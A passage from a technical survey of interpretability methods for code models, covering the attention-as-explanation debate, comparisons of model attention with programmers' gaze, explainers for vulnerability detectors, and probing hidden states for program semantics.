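Wan and colleagues used the same score with the same threshold of 0.3, and they also did not measure recall. Saad and Sharma also rescaled the contributions to lie between 0 and 1, so the threshold may select a different number of pairs than it does for weights. The comparison therefore has the weakness that Anand and colleagues described. The point about the multiplication does not depend on this comparison, because it follows from how a transformer works.

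### The dispute over attention as explanation

All of this research compares attention with the program. Explaining a model's output also requires a link between attention and that output, which researchers had debated before they turned to code.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention explains the predictions of text classifiers. Their main model was a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions, then combines its hidden states with one attention layer into a single vector for the prediction. They argued that if attention explains the prediction, it should agree with other measures of importance, and different attention weights should lead to a different prediction.

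The first test compared attention with gradients and with the effect of deleting one word at a time, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. In recurrent networks, the average correlation between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and class. In a simpler network that processed every word separately, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.84. The gap is probably because a recurrent network mixes each word with its neighbours before applying attention, so the weight on one position covers more than one word. Transformers also mix tokens, in every layer.

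For the second test, Jain and Wallace kept the trained network fixed and searched for attention weights that were as different as possible from the original ones but gave almost the same output. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste". They found other weights that highlighted "was", and the predicted probability of a positive review was 0.01 both times. Shuffling the original weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They concluded that nobody should present the highlighted words as responsible for the prediction.

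Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the first result but not the second. They argued that the parts of the network that compute attention weights are trained together with the rest, so no trained model would produce the weights inserted from outside. They also pointed out that attention may offer *an* explanation even when another exists.

They then tested whether the classifiers needed attention by setting all the weights equal. The F1 score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on a news dataset, but from 0.775 to 0.706 on hospital records of diabetes. Alternative weights are no evidence against attention on the news dataset, because the model there barely depends on its weights.

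In another test, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the learned weights to a simple network that processes each word without its context. On the diabetes records, this network scored 0.753 with the learned weights, 0.699 when it learned its own, and 0.404 with equal weights. They also trained whole models to make the usual predictions with unusual attention. Weights from these models helped the simple network much less on three of the four datasets, including the diabetes records, where it scored 0.503. The learned weights therefore carried information about which words matter, and a second model could use it.

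The two papers are largely compatible. Jain and Wallace showed that a reader cannot infer from a high weight that the prediction depended on that word, and Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that the weights still contain useful information. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) describes a later method that further weakens the case for attention as an explanation by training models to put little weight on chosen tokens that their predictions demonstrably rely on.

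The studies of syntax in code models mostly support Wiegreffe and Pinter's more modest claim. Attention in CodeBERT is not arbitrary, since researchers can rebuild part of the syntax tree from it. But Wan and colleagues, Anand and colleagues, and Saad and Sharma did not test whether changing attention weights changes the model's output, so their results do not answer Jain and Wallace's objection. Saad and Sharma's analysis even strengthens that objection by showing how a token can have a high weight and contribute almost nothing.

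The dispute also does not carry over directly. As *The elephant in the interpretability room* notes, most of it concerned networks with a single attention mechanism. CodeBERT has 144 heads, and information can also pass between layers through the residual stream, bypassing attention. Changing one head might not change the output because other heads compensate.

Some evidence from code connects attention with predictions. Anand and colleagues cite experiments in which the tokens left after SIVAND-style reduction overlapped heavily with the high-attention tokens. This is a form of the agreement that Jain and Wallace asked for, though the reduction shows only which tokens are enough for the prediction.

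### Where developers look

Researchers have also judged attention by whether it falls on the tokens a programmer would consider important. Haji Mohammadkhani, Tantithamthavorn and Hemmati (2022), in *Explaining Transformer-based Code Models*, grouped the attention of CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT by token type. The models attended most to the method's name and arguments when writing documentation, and to syntax tokens when translating Java into C#. The researchers expected this and concluded that the models had mostly learned what they were supposed to, which follows only if attention shows what the models use.

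Other researchers measured programmers instead of relying on their own expectations. In *Follow-up Attention*, Paltenghi, Pandita and colleagues (2022) recorded the eye movements of 25 developers in 92 sessions as they worked in an ordinary code editor and answered questions such as whether two threads could block each other forever. They gave the same files and questions to three open models, CodeGen, InCoder and GPT-J. Almost 70% of the developers' answers were at least partly correct, compared with 36 to 39% of the models'.

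Paltenghi and colleagues compared how long developers looked at each character with how much attention the model assigned to it. The rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 no relation, was 0.22 for CodeGen, 0.20 for InCoder and 0.04 for GPT-J, which was trained mainly on ordinary text. For InCoder, agreement was higher when the developer and the model were both right than when both were wrong. The other two models showed no significant difference.

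Agreement was much better when they used attention to predict where a developer would look next. Their method, follow-up attention, compares the attention that one token receives in one layer with the attention that another token receives in the next layer. It gives the pair a high score if the same tokens attend to both. The method is meant to imitate a reader who looks at one place and then jumps to another.

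For each position in the code, Paltenghi and colleagues compared the method's three top-ranked lines with the three lines the developer was most likely to visit next. The overlap was 47%, compared with 42.3% when the predictions came from another developer's session. The rank correlation over all lines, however, was higher between developers (0.56) than between the method and developers (0.49). Early layers were enough for good predictions, so the method may depend on fairly simple similarities between tokens rather than on how CodeGen works out its answer.

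Li, McMillan and colleagues (2024), in *Do Machines and Humans Focus on Similar Code?*, found no such agreement. They compared eye-tracking data from 27 programmers writing summaries of Java methods with the focus of six model set-ups, including GPT-4, StarCoder and Code Llama. They measured the models' focus with SHAP instead of attention weights, because GPT-4's weights are not public.

For each pairing of a model with a measure of gaze, the correlation was statistically significant in at most 22% of the 68 methods. Some of these significant correlations were positive and others negative, so their averages were about zero or lower. Correlations between models were much higher, averaging 0.55 to 0.76. How closely the models matched programmers was unrelated to an expert's ratings of the summaries for accuracy, completeness, conciseness and readability.

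The two studies differ in task, language, models and measure, so their results do not contradict each other. Li and colleagues report that an earlier comparison by Paltenghi and Pradel also found poor agreement between self-attention and programmers' attention in summarisation. The task may therefore matter as much as the method.

### Words that programmers mark

Gaze data are expensive to collect. In *Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers*, Kou, Chen and colleagues (2024) instead had two programmers mark the important words, about 7 of every 30, in 1,138 short descriptions of Python tasks. Six models, from InCoder with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-4, then wrote programs from the descriptions.

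Kou and colleagues use "attention" for any score of how much a word matters to a model. They compared twelve ways of computing it: six from attention weights, four from gradients and two from changes to the input. When they took each model's top five words, one method agreed best with the programmers. It replaces a word with the language model BERT's prediction, has the model write the program again, and measures how much the program changes. Its agreement with the programmers averaged 0.27 across the five open models, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Agreement for the six methods based on attention weights was between 0.00 and 0.12.

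GPT-4 had the lowest agreement with programmers by word replacement. Among the top ten words, its agreement was 0.17 by that method, clearly below the other five models, but 0.20 by SHAP, slightly above them. Kou and colleagues suggest that very large models may have developed a way of reasoning unlike a programmer's, but GPT-4's results are weak evidence for this because the direction of the difference depends on the method.

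They also examined 211 wrong programs, 172 by CodeGen and 39 by GPT-4, to see whether attention could explain the errors. They found an explanation in one of five patterns for 57 programs (27%), which included 31% of CodeGen's and 8% of GPT-4's. In one case, the task was to match an "a" followed by zero or more "b"s. CodeGen wrote code that required at least one "b", and none of the words it attended to most were in the phrase "followed by zero or more".

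In the largest group, 25 of the 57 programs, the model attended to the right word but misunderstood it. When asked for the nth Bell number, for instance, CodeGen attended to "bell" but computed a factorial. Missing attention accounts for the other 32 programs, or 15% of the sample. Kou and colleagues did not examine correct programs in the same way, so we don't know how often a model fails to attend to an important word and still succeeds. The missing attention may therefore be a coincidence in some of the 32 programs.

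In a user study, 22 students saw descriptions with ten words highlighted by SHAP, by a gradient method or by attention weights. They rated how well the highlights matched their own attention, giving SHAP 5.13 out of 7, the gradient method 4.59 and attention weights 3.62. They also preferred SHAP's highlights for use in their work. Yet for CodeGen, the model in the study, Kou and colleagues had measured less agreement with the marked words for SHAP (0.17) than for the gradient method (0.31), so the students' impression of the match differed from the measured one. After seeing all the highlights, 14 of the 22 students still said they did not trust the model.

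### Why agreement with programmers measures plausibility

Li and colleagues note that long or frequent fixations indicate mental effort, so a programmer may look longest at a line because it is hard to read. People who mark words are giving their opinion of what the task requires. Neither gaze nor marked words show what a particular model computed, which is why Jacovi and Goldberg exclude human judgement from tests of faithfulness.

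A wrong explanation can therefore have high agreement, as with the detector that relied on the name `total`, and a correct one can have low agreement. In Li and colleagues' data, the models seemed to depend more on comments and literal values than programmers did, and less on method calls. If they do, a faithful explanation has to highlight the comments, which will lower its agreement score.

Agreement with programmers' attention also does not show which model is better. In Kou and colleagues' comparison, the closest match with the words programmers marked, 0.48, came from the last attention layer of CodeParrot. CodeParrot solved 3.58% of the tasks, while GPT-4 solved 67%.

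Agreement with programmers' attention is still the right measure for some purposes. A code editor that suggests which line to read next has to predict what developers find relevant, whether or not the model used those lines in its own answer. Follow-up attention predicted relevance about as well as another developer's history did. A developer who wants to know why a model wrote a particular line would learn more from changing the suspected part of the prompt and running the model again, because that tests whether the model used it.

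The evidence also comes from older models. CodeBERT dates from 2020, and the open models in the comparisons with programmers had at most 16 billion parameters. Companies with closed models generally do not release attention weights, so outsiders cannot repeat the syntax analysis on most leading coding assistants. Researchers still use attention as an explanation, as in *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code*.

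## Highlighted lines in vulnerability detectors

A vulnerability detector predicts whether a piece of code, usually a single function, contains a security flaw. To narrow a warning down to particular lines, researchers use explanation methods (explainers) that score each line by how much it contributed to the prediction. They can compare the highlighted lines with the lines that a patch changed. The patch is a more reliable reference than where programmers look, but neither shows what the detector used.

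### From a function to a warning

Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Fidelity*, give an example of a vulnerable C++ function, simplified here:

```cpp
void copy_text() {
    char *data = new char[50];
    memset(data, 'A', 49);
    data[49] = '\0';
    char dest[100];
    memset(dest, 'C', 99);
    dest[99] = '\0';
    memmove(dest, data, strlen(dest));
}
```

The text in `dest` is 99 characters long, so `memmove` copies 99 bytes out of `data`, which holds only 50. The `memmove` line is the triggering line. The fixing lines are the three lines that create and fill `data`, because the standard repair changes them to make `data` 100 bytes long.

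Some detectors read the function as a sequence of tokens. Graph-based detectors use a graph network, in which each node starts with a vector that encodes its text and each layer adds information from neighbouring nodes. After the last layer, the network combines the node vectors into one, often by summing them, and a small classifier turns the result into a probability. The detector reports a vulnerability if the probability is above 0.5.

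The training data typically have one label for each whole function, such as "vulnerable" for the version before a patch and "safe" for the version after it. These labels do not identify which line matters.

### How explainers score the lines

*Gradient times input* multiplies each entry of a token's input vector by the gradient of the output with respect to that entry, then adds up the products:

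score(i) = Σₖ x(i, k) · ∂p/∂x(i, k)

Here x(i, k) is entry k of the vector for token i, and p is the predicted probability. If a token's vector is (0.5, −1.0) and the gradient is (0.4, 0.1), its score is 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10. In a linear model, replacing the vector with zeros would lower p by exactly this score. Detectors are not linear, so the score only approximates the change in p.

*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) starts from the output and works backwards. At each layer it divides the relevance of a unit among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what each contributed:

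R(j) = Σₖ [a(j)·w(j, k) / Σₘ a(m)·w(m, k)] · R(k)

where R is relevance, a(j) is the activation of unit j, and w(j, k) is the weight from unit j to unit k. If a unit with relevance 0.6 received 2 from one unit and 1 from another, they get 0.4 and 0.2. The total stays roughly constant from layer to layer until it reaches the input. A version for graphs, GNN-LRP, scores paths along the edges. DeepLIFT also works backwards, but it measures differences from a neutral reference input.

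*Grad-CAM* uses the hidden states of the last graph layer. Each position k in these vectors forms a feature map, with one value for every node. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the N nodes to get a weight for each map, then uses the weights to score the nodes:

w(k) = (1/N) Σₙ ∂p/∂h(n, k)

score(n) = Σₖ w(k) · h(n, k)

By the last layer, the vector at `memmove` also contains information from neighbouring statements, so a high score there could be due to the allocation of `data` rather than to `memmove` itself.

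*GNNExplainer* learns a separate mask for each function. The mask assigns every edge a number between 0 and 1, which scales the information passing along that edge. The numbers start at random, and gradient descent adjusts them so that the detector keeps its original answer with as few edges as possible. The statements joined by the highest-scoring edges form the explanation. PGExplainer instead trains one network to predict the masks for all functions, and SubgraphX searches for a connected part of the graph.

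LRP and Grad-CAM use the detector's internal values, and gradient times input uses its gradients. LIME and SHAP need only the detector's outputs on altered copies of the code. GNNExplainer is a borderline case. *Explaining Graph Neural Networks for Vulnerability Discovery* (Ganz, Härterich and colleagues, 2021) classes it as a black-box method, and it uses no hidden states, but it trains its mask by gradient descent, which requires passing gradients back through the detector.

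### High fidelity with low line coverage

Cheng and colleagues applied ten explainers to seven detectors. They used five graph explainers, including Grad-CAM and GNNExplainer, on four graph-based detectors (DeepWuKong, IVDetect, Reveal and Devign). For three recurrent networks that read tokens (VulDeePecker, SySeVR and TokenLSTM), they used LIME, SHAP, gradient times input, LRP and a second version of DeepLIFT. They took the code from SARD, a collection of largely artificial test programs, and Big-Vul, a dataset of real C and C++ vulnerabilities. They explained a detector's predictions only for vulnerable functions that it had flagged.

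Their first measure, fidelity, is the same as comprehensiveness, the average fall in the predicted probability after removing the highest-scoring tokens or nodes. The second is line coverage, defined here as the share of the tokens or nodes in the known lines that the explainer highlighted. They computed coverage separately for triggering lines and fixing lines. For GNNExplainer on IVDetect, fidelity on SARD was between 74 and 92%, while triggering-line coverage ranged from 7 to 64% and fixing-line coverage from 18 to 66%.

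Much of this range probably comes from the number of highlighted nodes, which varied from one to seven. In a later experiment with the same explainer and detector on part of SARD, Cheng and colleagues gave the results for each number:

| Highlighted nodes | Fidelity | Triggering-line coverage | Fixing-line coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 3% | 16% |
| 3 | 77% | 39% | 45% |
| 5 | 64% | 61% | 63% |
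| 7 | 57% | 68% | 69% |

Removing the top node cut the predicted probability of a flaw to almost zero, although that node was rarely on the triggering line. Removing more nodes then had a smaller effect, which would be strange if every highlighted node were evidence of a flaw. Damaging the input may itself change the output, as with deleted tokens.

The token-based detectors showed a similar gap. With seven highlighted tokens, LIME had a fidelity of 86% on SySeVR, compared with 13% for random tokens. Yet the highlighted tokens covered only 21% of the tokens in the fixing lines. Random tokens covered 15%, and the highest possible coverage was 86%.

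An explainer may be faithful to the detector even if it covers few of the triggering lines. The repaired version of `copy_text` contains the same `memmove` line, so a detector cannot tell the two versions apart by that line alone. When Cheng and colleagues hid the triggering lines from three detectors, the predicted probability fell by only 0.03 to 0.14, compared with 0.18 to 0.53 when they hid the fixing lines. A faithful explainer should therefore favour the fixing lines, but most of the explainers did not cover these well either.

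### Disagreement, stability and robustness

In *Interpreters for GNN-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2023), Hu, Wang and colleagues tested six graph explainers on the same four graph-based designs, trained on Big-Vul. Different explainers' highlights overlapped by less than 35% on average for every detector.

One measure of an explanation's effectiveness is how much the highlighted lines overlap with a reference set, calculated as the number of lines in both divided by the number in either. In one example, an image-processing function stores a height in a variable that can become negative. The program then skips a resizing step and later writes outside the image's memory. The patch changes the variable's type on line 11, and following the variable forward from there gives a reference set of lines 11, 13, 14, 15 and 19. GNNExplainer highlighted lines 1, 2, 4, 10, 11, 15 and 21. Two of the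 ten distinct lines are in both sets, so the overlap is 0.2. Under the second measure, an explanation is correct if it includes a patched line, so this one is correct because it includes line 11. No explainer reached an average of 70% on either measure.

To test stability, Hu and colleagues retrained each detector with slightly different settings, such as batch size or vector length, and compared the highlights for the two versions. SubgraphX was the most stable, with about 80% overlap on three of the four detectors. GNN-LRP, DeepLIFT and GNNExplainer averaged less than 40% overlap.

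To test robustness, they rewrote the functions without changing their behaviour. Just renaming the variables reduced the overlap to about 60% even for the best explainer, PGExplainer, and to less than 25% for GNNExplainer. After 15 kinds of rewriting, GNNExplainer's overlap was below 10%.

As with other stability tests, the explanation may have changed because the detector used different features of the code. Hu and colleagues kept only functions that the detector flagged in every version, but it can flag different versions for different reasons. SubgraphX may also be stable partly because it depends less on the detector. It was among the least effective methods at finding the flaws.

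### Crashes as a reference

Patches are an imperfect reference because developers can repair a flaw far from the place where it does damage. The datasets also contain mistakes, and Cheng and colleagues cite an analysis of real-world vulnerability datasets that found errors in 20 to 71% of the labels.

Ganz, Rall and colleagues, in *Hunting for Truth* (2023), used crashes as ground truth instead. A fuzzer runs software on many generated inputs to make it crash, and a directed fuzzer steers these inputs towards chosen lines. The researchers aimed a directed fuzzer at the ten lines that an explainer had ranked highest in each flagged function, ran it for an hour, and replayed every crash in a debugger. They call each crash location local ground truth because it is a known fault in one place rather than a complete list of the program's flaws.

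They scored the explainers on three criteria:

- the number of crashes per execution path that the fuzzer found
- the share of highlighted lines that the program passed through on its way to a crash
- the distance from those lines to the crash

The tests used three open-source libraries that were not in the detectors' training data. Crashing runs passed through 15.5% of the lines GNNExplainer highlighted, the highest share for any method, compared with 8.2% of lines chosen at random from functions known to be vulnerable. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, highlighted lines closer to the crashes than the other methods did.

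The method misses flaws that do not cause a crash or that the fuzzer cannot reach in time, and some crashes may come from a different bug nearby. It also tests only whether an explanation leads to a real fault, not whether the explanation is faithful to the model.

A highlighted line can be close to a crash without changing the detector's prediction, as in an example from libxml2, a library for reading XML files. A function that joins two strings calls a helper to count the characters. For a very long string, the counter overflows and becomes negative, so the program reserves too little memory and crashes when it copies the text. SmoothGrad highlighted two lines in the helper, while GNNExplainer highlighted the line that reserves the memory, which is closer to the crash. The detector Reveal stopped flagging the code when Ganz and colleagues removed SmoothGrad's lines, but not when they removed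 GNNExplainer's line.

GNNExplainer does better here on distance to the crash, but the deletions suggest that SmoothGrad was closer to what Reveal relied on. Ganz and colleagues consider the link to the real flaw more important, which is reasonable for an analyst looking for the bug but would be the wrong criterion for deciding whether to trust Reveal on other code.

### A failed explainer or a shortcut

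An explainer may highlight a line unrelated to the flaw because it misrepresents the detector, or because it accurately reflects a detector that relies on an irrelevant clue. The second case is called shortcut learning. The network has learned something that predicts the label in its training data but is not part of the flaw, like the variable name `total` in the earlier example. Line coverage is low in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them. Deletion can help, but only if the detector handles the damaged input sensibly.

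Changes give clearer evidence when they leave the code valid and their effect on the flaw is known. Cheng and colleagues manually repaired vulnerable SARD functions that the detectors had flagged, using new kinds of fixes. In `copy_text`, for example, one could shrink `dest` to 50 bytes or copy only 50 bytes, instead of enlarging `data`. The repairs used only tokens that already occurred in SARD, so that unfamiliar tokens could not explain the result.

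The detectors recognised only 10 to 32% of these repaired functions as safe, 55 to 87 percentage points below their accuracy on the original repairs. This test involves no explainer, so the error must come from the detectors, which had apparently learned what the usual repair looks like. The result applies to SARD, where most flaws have one standard repair, and detectors trained on more varied code might do better.

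Cheng and colleagues found another shortcut by accident. DeepWuKong replaces variable names with numbered labels, and a fault in this step gave the same variable different numbers in the vulnerable and repaired versions of a function. DeepWuKong classified both versions correctly, but misclassified both when the researchers changed the numbering.

There is also evidence that explainers fail. Ganz and colleagues (2021) noticed that many explainers gave high scores to the root of the syntax tree, which represents the whole function. Removing the root nodes lowered the accuracy of three detectors by only 8, 5 and 0 percentage points. They took this as a hint that the explainers gave the root more weight than the detectors did. The 0 is uninformative because that detector's accuracy was only 56% before the removal.

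Cheng and colleagues also changed what detectors had to learn and checked whether the explanations changed accordingly. They retrained three detectors on pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions that differed almost only in the fixing lines. In the clearest case, TokenLSTM, hiding the fixing lines after retraining lowered the predicted probability by 0.59, up from 0.53 before, so the detector depended on them slightly more. With seven highlighted tokens, SHAP's coverage of these lines rose from 21% to 34%. Coverage rose by five or six percentage points for LIME, LRP and gradient times input, but fell slightly for DeepLIFT. SHAP does not use the network's internal features, so access to them was no clear advantage here.

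The results for Reveal are less clear. Grad-CAM's coverage of the fixing lines rose from 40% to 68%, GNNExplainer's hardly changed, and PGExplainer's fell from 65% to 50%. Cheng and colleagues take the rise as a sign that Grad-CAM tracks changes in the detector. But hiding the fixing lines affected Reveal slightly less after retraining than before, so the detector may not have changed in the way they expected.

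A developer can run a smaller version of these tests on a single warning. For example, if an explainer highlights `memset(dest, 'C', 99)` in `copy_text`, the developer can change `C` to `D`, which leaves the flaw in place. If the detector then labels the function safe, the highlight was right and the detector uses a shortcut. If no rewrite of the line that keeps the flaw changes the detector's output, the explainer has probably failed, although a second clue elsewhere in the function might be enough to trigger the warning.

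### Counterfactual explainers and more robust detectors

One response has been to search directly for changes that reverse the warning. Chu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Neural Networks for Vulnerability Detection*, developed CFExplainer, which learns an edge mask as GNNExplainer does but with the opposite goal. It looks for the smallest set of edges whose removal makes the detector call the function safe, by minimising

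loss = α · p(original label after masking) + (1 − α) · distance between the two graphs

The first term rewards a changed prediction, the second rewards a small change, and α sets the balance between them. In an example from FFmpeg, a video-processing library, a server can send a negative number as the size of a block of data. The function uses this number to calculate how much to write and then writes outside its memory. Removing the data-flow edge from the number to the calculation alone reverses the warning, and this edge points the developer to the missing check.

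On Big-Vul, Chu and colleagues compared CFExplainer with six earlier explainers on four types of graph network. Its explanations included a patched statement in 54 to 61% of cases, compared with 53 to 61% for the best earlier method. Only about one in seven of the statements it highlighted was in the patch. CFExplainer also did best on how often removing the explanation reverses the warning, but this is what it optimises.

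The comparison also ranked the older methods differently. Hu and colleagues had found Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT the most effective on Big-Vul, whereas Chu and colleagues found that GNNExplainer did relatively well and Grad-CAM poorly. The two studies used different detectors, so a method that works well on one detector may not work well on another.

A counterfactual explanation identifies what the detector depends on. Chu and colleagues also treat this as the root cause of the flaw, which is justified only if the warning disappears because the flaw is gone. Most of the hand-made repairs removed the flaw but not the warning, which suggests that this condition often fails. Deleting one edge from a graph may also produce a graph that no real program has.

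In *Coca*, Cao, Sun and colleagues (2024) try to improve the detector before explaining its warnings, because an explainer applied to a fragile detector will reveal spurious clues. They rewrite each training function in six ways that preserve its meaning, such as renaming variables, reordering independent statements or turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop. Training then makes the vectors for versions of the same function more similar and those for different functions less similar. Coca's explainer looks for statements that are enough to produce the warning and whose removal reverses it, which combines the aims of GNNExplainer and CFExplainer.

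Cao and colleagues report better detection and explanations with three graph-based detectors. The training should reduce reliance on shortcuts that the rewriting disrupts, such as variable names. It does not discourage reliance on clues that survive all six changes, such as the size of a buffer in the standard repair.

### Line-level localisation in transformers

The detectors in these studies are mostly graph and recurrent networks. Pintore, Piras and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Line-Level Localization Ability of Learning-Based Code Vulnerability Detection Models*, examined three transformers: CodeBERT, CodeT5-Small and LineVul, which uses its own attention weights to point to vulnerable lines. They scored the lines with attention, integrated gradients and a version of LRP for transformers. They then compared the scores with the known faulty lines:

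alignment = Σ min(r(l), g(l)) / Σ max(r(l), g(l))

where r(l) is the relevance of line l, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and g(l) is 1 for a faulty line and 0 for any other. The sums run over all lines in the function.

LineVul and CodeT5-Small, trained and tested on Big-Vul, had F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.93 but alignment scores of only 0.08 to 0.12. Pintore and colleagues conclude that most of the correct warnings depend on lines outside the flaw.

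These scores need a baseline, because an explainer with no information could reach similar values. For example, if two of a function's 20 lines are faulty and an explainer gives every line a relevance of 1, the alignment is 2/20, or 0.10. Detectors trained on another dataset, Devign, had F1 scores of only 0.10 to 0.13 on the same test functions, but their alignment was 0.09 to 0.14. About 40% of the vulnerable functions were too long for the models, which received only the beginning, so some faulty lines may have been missing from the input.

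In one example from Pintore and colleagues, CodeBERT, trained on Devign, seems to have used a shortcut to flag a vulnerable function. The faulty line copies a string with `strcpy`, which does not check the length, but the model's first-layer attention was high on several other lines, including a call to `memcpy`. Of the 10,018 vulnerable functions in Devign, 766 contain `memcpy` and only 36 contain `strcpy`. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate `memcpy` with vulnerabilities.

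This is plausible, but `memcpy` may be just as common in safe functions, so the counts would be better evidence if they were compared with counts for those functions. The high attention is also weak evidence that the warning depended on the call. A direct test would be to replace `memcpy` with an equivalent loop, leave `strcpy` in place, and see whether the warning persists.

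## Probes for program behaviour in hidden states

A highlighted line shows where a model's evidence may lie, but not what the model computed from it. A model that completes `mean` correctly may only be continuing a familiar pattern, or it may have encoded that `total` holds a number. Researchers train probes on the model's hidden states to look for intermediate results of this kind.

### How a linear probe is trained

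Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model represents the types of variables. The researcher collects programs, labels each variable with a type checker, runs the programs through the model and saves the hidden state at each variable. The model's weights stay fixed throughout. The saved vectors and their labels then serve to train a small classifier, usually a linear one:

p = softmax(A·h + b)

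Here h is the hidden state, A is a matrix with one row per type, b is a list of constants, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Training adjusts only A and b. With just two types, number and text, the calculation needs only one weighted sum. If h is (2, −1), the weights are (0.5, −1) and the constant is −0.5, the score for "number" is 1.0 + 1.0 − 0.5 = 1.5, which gives a probability of 82%. Researchers measure accuracy on programs held back from training, and they typically train a separate probe for each layer.

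Karmakar and Robbes (2023) explain in *INSPECT* that the probe receives only the vector, not the program. High accuracy is still ambiguous. The model may have computed the type, so that the probe only reads it off. Or the hidden state may contain little more than the nearby tokens, such as the `= 0` after `total`, and the probe may have learned from its labels that variables set to 0 hold numbers. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task, provided that the hidden states preserve the input.

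### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They worked with English, where a common probing task is to predict a word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. "Run" might always count as an adverb, for example. No rule of grammar helps with such labels, so the probe has to identify the word and memorise its label. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

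selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested several probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe is the most accurate by a tenth of a percentage point, but it also memorises random labels almost perfectly, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but more selective (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe that memorises.

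Control accuracy depends on the hidden states as well as on the probe, so *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that it measures the probe alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best strategy for a control task is pure memorisation, which makes the task unlike real language.

A control also has to match the shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) examines hidden states from a model's written reasoning, where earlier and later steps have different success rates. A probe could do well just by recognising a step's position, so the control assigns random labels to positions instead of words.

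### What early probes of code models found

*Probing Pretrained Models of Source Codes* (Troshin and Chirkova, 2022) compared models such as CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5 on eight tasks. Linear probes could predict a token's place in the syntax tree, the data flow between variables, and whether a variable was in scope. In one kind of example, a Java program declares `y` inside an `if` block and prints it after the block ends, which is an error.

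The probes did much worse at recognising whether programs do the same thing. Troshin and Chirkova took 550 accepted and 384 rejected Python solutions to a single programming contest problem and trained probes to tell them apart. The probes were only slightly better than a classifier that counts tokens and ignores their order. For this task, Troshin and Chirkova averaged the hidden states of all tokens in a program, which may have blurred the small differences between right and wrong solutions.

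Karmakar and Robbes probed eight code models on 15 tasks and found that BERT, a model trained on ordinary prose, competed with them on some. They also warned that some earlier datasets were too easy. In Troshin and Chirkova's scope task, always answering that the variable had been declared is right about 90% of the time. In *Unveiling Code Pre-Trained Models*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2024) again found syntax easier to recover than semantics. Control flow (the order in which statements can run) was the hardest of the program structures they tried. The large models StarCoder and CodeLlama had no great advantage over much smaller ones.

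Anand and colleagues objected that these studies assume linear encoding. If a property is present in a form that no weighted sum can extract, a linear probe will miss it. They used DirectProbe, which sorts the vectors into clusters that each contain a single label, without training a classifier. Linear encoding should produce as many clusters as there are labels. One task was to decide whether a keyword and another token have the same parent in the syntax tree. This task has two labels, but the last layers of eight models produced between three and seven clusters.

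Anand and colleagues conclude that code models encode syntax and data flow nonlinearly, but their figures contain exceptions. For the distance in the tree between a keyword and a name, which has five labels, four of the eight models produced exactly five clusters. Troshin and Chirkova had also tried nonlinear probes and got results similar to their linear ones. The possibility of nonlinear encoding still matters for negative results, because a failed linear probe does not show that the information is missing.

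DirectProbe also found that some information was only weakly encoded in any form. For GraphCodeBERT, accuracy in predicting the distance between a keyword and a name fell from 79% at distance 2 to 49% at distance 6. These distances distinguish constructs such as `if a:` and `if a == b:`, so Anand and colleagues infer that the models represent such differences poorly.

Choosing a probe involves a trade-off, because a linear probe can miss information the model has encoded, while a nonlinear probe can compute the answer itself even when the model has not.

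### A language model trained on robot programs

In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2024) asked whether a model trained only to predict the next token can come to represent what programs do, and developed a test that allows for nonlinear probes. Their programs were in Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid, and used five instructions: `move`, `turnLeft`, `turnRight`, `putMarker` and `pickMarker`. The programs had no loops or conditions, so each instruction led to exactly one new state.

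Jin and Rinard generated 500,000 random programs of 6 to 10 instructions and ran each one on five random 8-by-8 grids. Each training text consisted of the five starting grids with their final grids, followed by the program, and left out the grids in between. They trained a transformer with 350 million parameters from scratch on these texts. To test it, they gave it new pairs of grids and counted how often it wrote a program that turned every starting grid into its final grid.

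Training went through three phases, which Jin and Rinard call babbling, syntax acquisition and semantics acquisition. In the first half of training, the model's programs were repetitive and about 10% were correct. At one point it answered every request with nine `pickMarker` instructions. In the second phase, between 50% and 75% of the way through training, its programs became as varied as real ones, but only 25% were correct by the end of the phase. In the last quarter, variety hardly changed while the share of correct programs rose to 92.4%.

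For each instruction the model wrote, the researchers averaged its hidden state over all layers and trained probes to predict three facts about the robot after that instruction: its direction, its position relative to the start, and whether it faced an obstacle. The combined score, a geometric mean of the three accuracies, was 63.2% for a linear probe, 79.1% for a probe with one hidden layer, and 82.3% for one with two. The scores rose with the share of correct programs over the second half of training. This is consistent with the model writing better programs because it tracks the robot, but many quantities rise during training without causing each other.

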